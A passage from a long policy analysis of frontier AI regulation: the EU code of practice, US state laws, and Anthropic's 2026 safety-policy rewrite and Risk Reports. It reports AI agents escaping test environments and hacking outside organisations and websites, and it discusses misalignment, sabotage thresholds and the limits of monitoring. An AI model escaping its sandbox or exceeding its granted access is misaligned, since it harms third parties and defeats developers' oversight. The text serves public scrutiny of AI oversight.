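| New Model Report every six months | Required for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk |
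| Published summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests on a smaller or cheaper version of the same model. Because a provider must know how the reference model works, it can't justify its own model by comparing it to a rival's closed model, about which it knows little.

The code's treatment of older models is harder to defend. Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 were both on the market before 10 July 2025, so either could serve as a reference model without being assessed under the code. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for CBRN weapons. The model's safeguards may well have made the remaining risk acceptable, but the code would let Anthropic rely on that conclusion without first testing it under the new rules.

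The code also leaves unclear whether a model that skipped outside testing can later become a reference. If it can, the code has the same weakness as any rule that compares each model only with the one before it. If a reference loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

### How the drafts changed

The European Commission published drafts of the code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. All three left it to the provider to define its risk tiers and the conditions for going ahead. The introduction to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes clarifications, extra detail and more attention to proportionality. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* focused on simplifying the text. The final version was due by 2 May 2025 and came out ten weeks late.

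The most disputed change reduced the number of risks for which providers would need acceptance criteria. The first draft listed six: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, only four remained compulsory, and discrimination had moved to a list of risks that providers could choose to consider.

Lawmakers who had helped negotiate the Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, that the Act did not allow providers to treat risks to fundamental rights as optional. Large developers had pressed for a code that added nothing to the Act. The Act's definition of systemic risk gave the narrower list some support, because such a risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate.

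The final text is stricter than the third draft but does not return to the first draft's approach. The compulsory list still has four risks, but providers must now draw on a wider set of examples, including discrimination and privacy, when they look for other risks. If a provider finds that one of these is systemic, it must set acceptance criteria for it, though it can use something other than tiers if tiers are unsuitable. The provider can also conclude that the risk is not systemic, in which case it does not have to set criteria.

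The final code no longer treats automated AI research as a separate risk, but covers it under loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, however, all have thresholds for it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

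Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover if that turnover is above €500 million. The provider must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently, and the Commission has to hear its side first. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that a company can be liable merely for refusing a request for information, and that companies headquartered outside the EU can be liable too.

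The Commission began by sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In October, Virkkunen said that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

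That question had become pressing over the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

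On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

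### Does the Act cover internal testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, which the Act may not cover. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. A separate clause excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. On a plain reading, the first exclusion covers an accident during a test of an unreleased model, and lawyers raised this objection in October.

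Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, because providers must assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which they could hardly do if they ignored everything that happened before release. But a duty that begins when a model goes on the market might only require the provider to have reviewed the model's development by then, not to have acted safely throughout it.

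The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials that gather data outside a laboratory. Neither company planned for its agent to leave the test environment, so an agent's attacks on real companies are weak grounds for arguing that the exclusion does not apply.

A better argument depends on what each company was already doing with the model. The exclusion ends once a model is on the market, so it would not cover further tests of a released model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) discusses when internal use can also bring a model under the Act, based on a passage in the Act's preamble about internal processes that are essential to a product offered to outsiders or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model to run part of a public service might therefore be covered,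 while one that had only tested the model probably would not be.

The code calls for risk management throughout a model's life, including before release, and gives signatories five days to report a serious cyberattack after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so if the law's exclusion for testing applies, the Commission could not fine them for breaking those commitments during a test.

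Under the code, a provider has to update its Model Report when a serious incident involving a similar model undermines the provider's reasons for calling a released model acceptable. Both companies had advanced models on sale in Europe when their agents escaped. The Commission may therefore be able to ask whether they reassessed those models afterwards, without having to establish authority over the tests themselves.

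## American state laws from SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

The European code lets each company choose its own limit on risk but gives a regulator the power to question that limit. Lawmakers in California and New York first took a more direct approach and tried to ban the release of any model that creates an unreasonable risk of disaster. Both legislatures passed the ban, but it is not law in either state today.

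### The ban in two bills

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It barred developers from offering such a model to customers or the public "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The ban also applied to internal deployment, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

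New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". As in the California bill, "deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, but the two bills defined critical harm differently.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | RAISE Act as passed (2025) |
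|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and crimes by a model, $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Same |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for | No separate category |
| Crimes by a model | The model acts with limited human oversight | The model acts with no meaningful human intervention |
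| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Nothing |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $10 million, then $30 million |

SB 1047 did not specify how many deaths counted as mass casualties, so New York's figure of 100 was an improvement. But New York's definition did not cover a hacker using a model's instructions to shut down a power grid, because a person would be directing the attack. If a person used a model to cause a critical harm, the developer would be responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

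SB 1047 also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than the models the bill covered. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's frontier model would have given it too.

Neither bill set a numerical threshold for "unreasonable". SB 1047 directed courts to consider several factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* described this as the ordinary common-law standard of reasonable care, which did not require anyone to prove a model safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argued that misreadings of the text had caused some of the dispute and influenced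 the final amendments.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for a new bill, SB 53. The new bill does not ban unreasonable risk, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described it as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

New York's ban got further, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The original text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so on paper the ban seems to have been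 in force for eight days.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's SB 53. This removed the ban and a separate duty to have safeguards that prevent unreasonable risk. The opening findings retain a trace of the old standard in the statement that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but such findings explain a law's purpose and do not create a duty that the attorney general could enforce.

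### What the three laws require instead

Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on 29 September 2025. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and New York's RAISE Act as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models in those states as in the rest of the country.

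The laws replace "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

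| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who manage the risk of critical incidents | None in the act | Similar to California's |
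| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The framework must explain how the company sets its capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The law doesn't set the capability thresholds itself. According to the law's findings, the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the main change for them was that failing to follow them became illegal.

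SB 53 also requires companies to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release, including a summary of their risk assessments. Google took about three weeks to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI took six weeks for Grok 4. If those models were above the compute threshold, the same delays would now break the law.

The rules on incidents are weaker than those in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that escapes a test environment and hacks another company, as OpenAI's did in 2026. The two earlier bills covered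 any model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured.

California considered stricter versions of SB 53. One draft required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

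Illinois restored the audit and set an earlier start date, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives as 1 January 2028. Under the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

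### A company that changes its own rule

Under a legal standard of safety, a court decides whether a company took too much risk. The company's own policy is evidence, but following it is not a complete defence. If the law instead requires a company to follow its own published standard, the court only compares what the company did with what it wrote, so the company can be penalised only for breaking limits it set itself.

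Suppose model M and its developer are large enough for SB 53 to apply. M multiplies novices' success by 2.5, above the framework's threshold of a doubling, so M needs the classifier. The classifier is ready, but the developer would prefer to release M without it.

On 1 March the developer weakens its rule by raising the threshold from a doubling to a tripling. It follows its own amendment procedure and publishes the new framework the same day. The law requires a justification, so the developer states, correctly, that three in four novices still fail with M's help (25 of 100 succeeded). On 2 March it releases M without the classifier and publishes a report with the test result, noting that 2.5 is below the new threshold.

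The developer has complied with SB 53. It followed the framework in force, published the change and did not lie. The law requires a justification for the change but sets no standard for it. The law also allows 30 days to publish a modified framework, so the developer might have been allowed to release M before publishing the change, though the attorney general could argue that the old version applied until the new one was published. If the developer had left the threshold alone and released M without the classifier, it would have broken the law and faced a fine of up to $1 million.

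By the developer's estimate, M without the classifier adds 20 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, or at least two expected deaths a year. With the classifier, the figure is 0.08. Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, but not under SB 53, the attorney general could have argued that leaving a working classifier switched off was unreasonable, even if the new framework allowed it. The developer could have disputed the estimate, and a court might have agreed with the developer.

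An Illinois audit would not change the result. Cooley (2026) describes the audits as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. An auditor could discover that M's real score was 3.2, or that staff had ignored the framework. But M's developer would pass, because the auditor checks compliance with the law, and the law lets the company set the threshold. SB 1047's audits would also have covered compliance with the ban.

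SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer can't publicly call the added risk negligible if its own analysts have told it otherwise. If it weakens its rule, it also has to do so publicly, and employees, customers and legislators can object. That deters a company that cares about its reputation, but it depends on someone noticing the change and understanding what it does.

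### The case for each design

The main argument for letting companies write the standard is that nobody yet knows how to write a good one into law. Anthropic, for example, found in the first year of its safety policy that several of its requirements were unworkable, and a legislature would have taken much longer to fix them. A published rule is also easier to enforce, because a prosecutor can show that a company skipped a promised test without having to convince a court that the model was dangerous.

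A general ban, on the other hand, leaves developers unsure what they may do. A company could follow a careful protocol exactly and still lose in court because a judge considered the remaining risk unreasonable. Risk estimates are so unreliable that two competent experts could easily disagree about M.

The case for a ban is that it applies even to companies whose own rules are weak. Under the three current laws, a developer that promises little has little to violate, and a prosecutor can use any precise commitment against it, so companies have a reason to replace figures with words such as "significant". They would gain less from vagueness under a ban, because a court could still find the release unreasonable.

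The argument from flexibility is also weaker than it seems, because SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act already let companies write and revise their own protocols, including their tests. The ban was a backstop for inadequate protocols, and removing it gave companies more legal certainty. A ban limited to flagrant cases, such as switching off a safeguard that the company's own estimates show to be important, might have kept most of the benefit with much less uncertainty.

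### How companies responded

Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework both use the law's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law set how large a harm each document had to address but let each company decide what probability of that harm to accept.

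Having two documents makes it less clear which promises are enforceable. If only the compliance framework counts as the company's "frontier AI framework", the company can break a stricter promise in its voluntary policy without being fined for failing to follow its framework. But the law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a prosecutor could argue that the voluntary policy is one too. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy.

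OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 315 while industry trade groups opposed it, da Costa reported in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, as Skadden notes. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill anyway and told reporters that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois. Developers will be able to meet the law's requirements by complying with designated federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

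Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused those harms intentionally or recklessly. SB 315 contains no such protection and leaves duties under other laws intact, so people harmed by M could still sue its developer for negligence even if the developer had fully followed its framework.

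## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the move to Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy less than two months after California's law came into force. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and the higher safety levels, and introduced regular reports on the risk from all the company's models. The threshold for AI research was one of the old rules that had become hardest to apply.

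### A threshold that was hard to rule out

Anthropic has had a threshold for models' ability to do AI research since October 2024, because a model that speeds up AI development could create new dangers faster than anyone can test for them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March 2025, split the threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Version 2.1 also dropped Anthropic's 2023 promise to write the next safety level's tests in advance. Critics invoked that promise when Opus 4 came out.

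Once a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this level, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it now published one for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the report, drawing on nonpublic evidence and its own tests of the model.

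Anthropic was therefore doing much of what AI R&D-4 required while maintaining that no model had reached it. That was sensible, since a model just below the threshold is probably about as risky as one just above it. But it also made crossing the threshold matter less. Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the lower level.

### What version 3.0 changed

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) with the versions in force during 2025.

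| Part of the rule | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe | Delay only in two situations, both defined by what competitors do |
| Safety levels above ASL-3 | Planned, but largely undefined | Dropped in favour of recommendations for the whole industry |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Kept, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
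| AI research threshold | Automates entry-level research, or dramatically accelerates progress | Compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Sabotage by a model | Covered by the duties at AI R&D-4 | A separate threshold for models with wide access to sensitive systems |
| Plans for new safeguards | No public roadmap | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with published goals |
| Overall assessment | Reports on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months |
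| Outside scrutiny | Yearly review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The same, plus outside review of some Risk Reports |

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model past the AI research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to argue that neither a team backed by a leading state nor their own staff, including the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such a model is to research better security, keep central logs of its critical development work, test its models for dangerous tendencies and publish what it finds. Anthropic says it cannot by itself guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe.

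Anthropic's plan for known chemical and biological weapons is much firmer. If the company had built the hypothetical model M, it would still need a classifier before general release, whatever its rivals did.

Roadmap goals are public targets that Anthropic grades itself on, not commitments. One goal from February was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that at least matched everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. The company promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it. Critics suspected it of something similar when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025.

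### When Anthropic still has to wait

Anthropic must delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones past the AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their safeguards before going ahead.

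Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and one rival has excellent safeguards while the other has poor ones. Neither clause applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its rivals are safe. It can therefore go ahead even if its own safeguards fall short of its recommendations. Anthropic worries most about this kind of situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor.

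Version 3.0 changed the default from stopping to continuing. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could already make an exception if a competitor was reckless, but it had to show that such a competitor existed.

### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company stops development while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but says it is likely enough to prepare for.

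Anthropic also says that its old thresholds did not settle arguments about risk, and its main example is biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This did little to resolve the questions left open by the release of Opus 4. The company had hoped that models crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it could not make a convincing public case from evidence it was unsure about itself.

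The higher safety levels also raised a practical problem. RAND considers its strictest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have made the ASL-4 and ASL-5 requirements easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

None of this explains why the pause requirement had to be removed. The 2023 policy called for a pause when adequate safeguards were out of reach, so the difficulty of building them does not justify abolishing it. Anthropic must also argue that pausing while rivals continue would do little good or even cause harm. That may be true if several rivals are equally advanced, but it is much less clear for a pause of a few weeks to repair a particular safeguard.

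It is harder to dismiss Anthropic's argument that burdensome duties gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. But if the company believes this, outsiders have reason to doubt its earlier findings, including the one it made about Opus 4.6 two weeks before the rewrite.

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, find that the rewrite kept some protections and dropped some commitments. Someone mainly concerned about current models could reasonably see it as a modest improvement in transparency. The lost commitments matter more for later models, which the pause was designed for.

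### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times by July 2026. Two of the revisions redefined the AI research threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from 2 April, explains that compressing two years of progress into one means doubling the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve. The February wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. To achieve 81-fold growth in one year while computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. AI would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace.

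Version 3.1 also added a second way to cross the threshold. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from 8 July, made the threshold harder to reach. Version 3.1 required progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI. Version 3.4 also requires it to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 14 points a year on some index, slower growth in computing power would now cut that to 7, and AI assistance brings it back to 14. That would meet the requirement in version 3.1, but version 3.4 would require 28 points a year.

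The threshold is meant to detect acceleration, and Anthropic reasons that if AI only offsets a slowdown, progress may continue at the same rate. But in the example, AI is responsible for half of all progress, and the pace would jump if growth in computing power recovered. A company in that position already depends heavily on AI systems to build their successors, which is one of the reasons for having the threshold.

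The May revision, version 3.3, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps the team | Replaces a scarce specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world |
| The team | Has moderate resources and expert backing | Has, for example, millions of dollars and people with recent PhDs |
| Damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

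The new wording covers somewhat smaller disasters, but a model now has to do much more to reach the threshold. A model that made a skilled team ten times faster without replacing a specialist could have crossed the old threshold but might not cross the new one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring others. Anthropic said only that the change would better track the threat it was concerned about.

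Other revisions strengthened oversight. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction, at least in general terms. But it also commits Anthropic to showing the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all regular-clearance staff. Version 3.0 had relied partly on those staff to object if Anthropic redacted too much from the public reports.

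Version 3.1 also stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this was appropriate, and the company now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic was already free to pause, and the wording does not require it to do so.

### The August Risk Report

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* accompanied version 3.0. A second report, published on 14 August, ran to 186 pages and covered the company's models as of 15 July. It assessed the risks from models undermining their developers or users, AI speeding up research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks were not among the main threats it covered, which Mowshowitz found odd.

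Misalignment means harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, in its section on misalignment, defines the expected harm from each kind as the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The report describes these quantities mostly in words. It calls severe, widespread, undetected misalignment "very unlikely" and says it is "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a resulting catastrophe.

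Those words are compatible with very different levels of risk. If "very unlikely" means 1% and safeguards prevent 75% of the harm, the expected harm is 0.25% of the full catastrophe. If it means 5% and safeguards prevent half the harm, the figure is 2.5%, ten times as high. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that the formula is true by definition but gives no method for estimating its terms.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz, it thought its arguments supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In June, seven weeks before raising the rating, Anthropic had settled on "very low" when it corrected the system card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models,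 which had called alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text.

The incidents also weaken one of the assessment's main arguments, that Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch a model trying to do serious harm. Mowshowitz points out that the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic did not notice until similar events at OpenAI led it to check its records.

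On AI research, Webull reported that Anthropic rated the risk "low" and said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident than before because models had begun to score too well on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement. By Anthropic's estimate, its models would also have been below the April threshold, so the July revision probably did not change the result.

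It is less clear whether the research rating rose. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives the February rating as "very low", while *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, describes it as staying at "low". Anthropic may have changed the rating after METR's review, since METR (2026) expected the company to amend the February report.

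The August report also covers Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and has no plan to release. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz. On a broader index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Reporting on a model that customers don't use is an advantage of the new method. But keeping the model from customers does little to reduce the risk from automated research, because that risk comes from using the model inside the company.

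### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic also disclosed a serious lapse in its protections against biological misuse. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that over eleven months, Anthropic's biological classifiers had not covered 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models.

The gap was probably less dangerous than an equally long one in a public product would have been, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and a company can usually identify them. But these classifiers are central to Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. Anthropic missed the gap in its February risk assessment and judged the risk to be higher after finding it, though its rating for known weapons was still no higher than "low".

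Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and Anthropic did so in its August report. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how many mistakes the company admitted. But the lapse shows how much a Risk Report depends on the company knowing what its systems are doing. Outside readers of the February report had no way to find the lapse.

### What outside reviewers could see

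Anthropic must commission an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. METR's reviews so far have gone beyond that minimum and have been useful. METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. When a review is compulsory, the policy restricts reviewers much less, forbidding them only from disclosing confidential information.

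METR had far more access for the research section. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the AI research threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day. AP (2026) summarised its finding as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Because that range extends well to either side of 2, it is unclear whether the company had reached a threshold set at 2. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence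 METR found most informative, saying that its release could help other developers move faster, so METR could publish its conclusions but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

### Anthropic declares the threshold met

On 2 November Anthropic warned in a share prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the AI research threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that a version filed a week earlier contained no such warning. The company also said it might rewrite the policy, and that it had noticed past accelerations of this kind only after they happened.

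Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true because the policy counts progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

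This lends some support to the argument about incentives, since Anthropic declared the threshold met once doing so no longer required it to stop. But the declaration also requires little now. Under version 2.1, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required new safeguards before Anthropic could continue. Under the current policy, the company's plans for this level were already under way, and it had completed at least three of its roadmap goals. Unless the Trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic may not even have to commission one yet, because that duty depends on a Risk Report covering a model that has itself crossed the threshold. The clause on having a clear lead does include models Anthropic will soon develop, but it applies only if no competitor is close.

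*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay Anthropic's chief executive published the same month (Amodei, 2026), argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Since February, Anthropic's policy has relied mostly on the company's willingness to do so.

### What would count as failing

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to stop if a model scored above the threshold and the safeguards were not ready. Risk Reports have no equivalent rule. The 2026 policy does not say what follows from a rating of "low", "moderate" or "high", so even a very bad rating might lead only to a longer explanation and more approvals. Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals'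 models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

An outside reviewer can reject Anthropic's reasoning, as METR did with part of the February report, but no decision under the policy requires the reviewer's agreement. If Anthropic discovers that a safeguard it described was partly switched off, as it did in August, it has to disclose the problem, and it has a reason to fix it because it promised to maintain ASL-3 protections. It has made no comparable promise to keep a fixed level of protection against risks other than chemical and biological weapons.

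Anthropic could add the missing rule without returning to the old safety levels. It could state in advance that if it rates a risk above "low", it will not use its newest model to train a successor until an outside reviewer with full access agrees that the safeguards are adequate. Developers dislike such rules because the evidence is uncertain and a reviewer may be wrong. Anthropic has been candid about that uncertainty, but its policy lets it decide, after seeing the results, how much uncertainty is acceptable.

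## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

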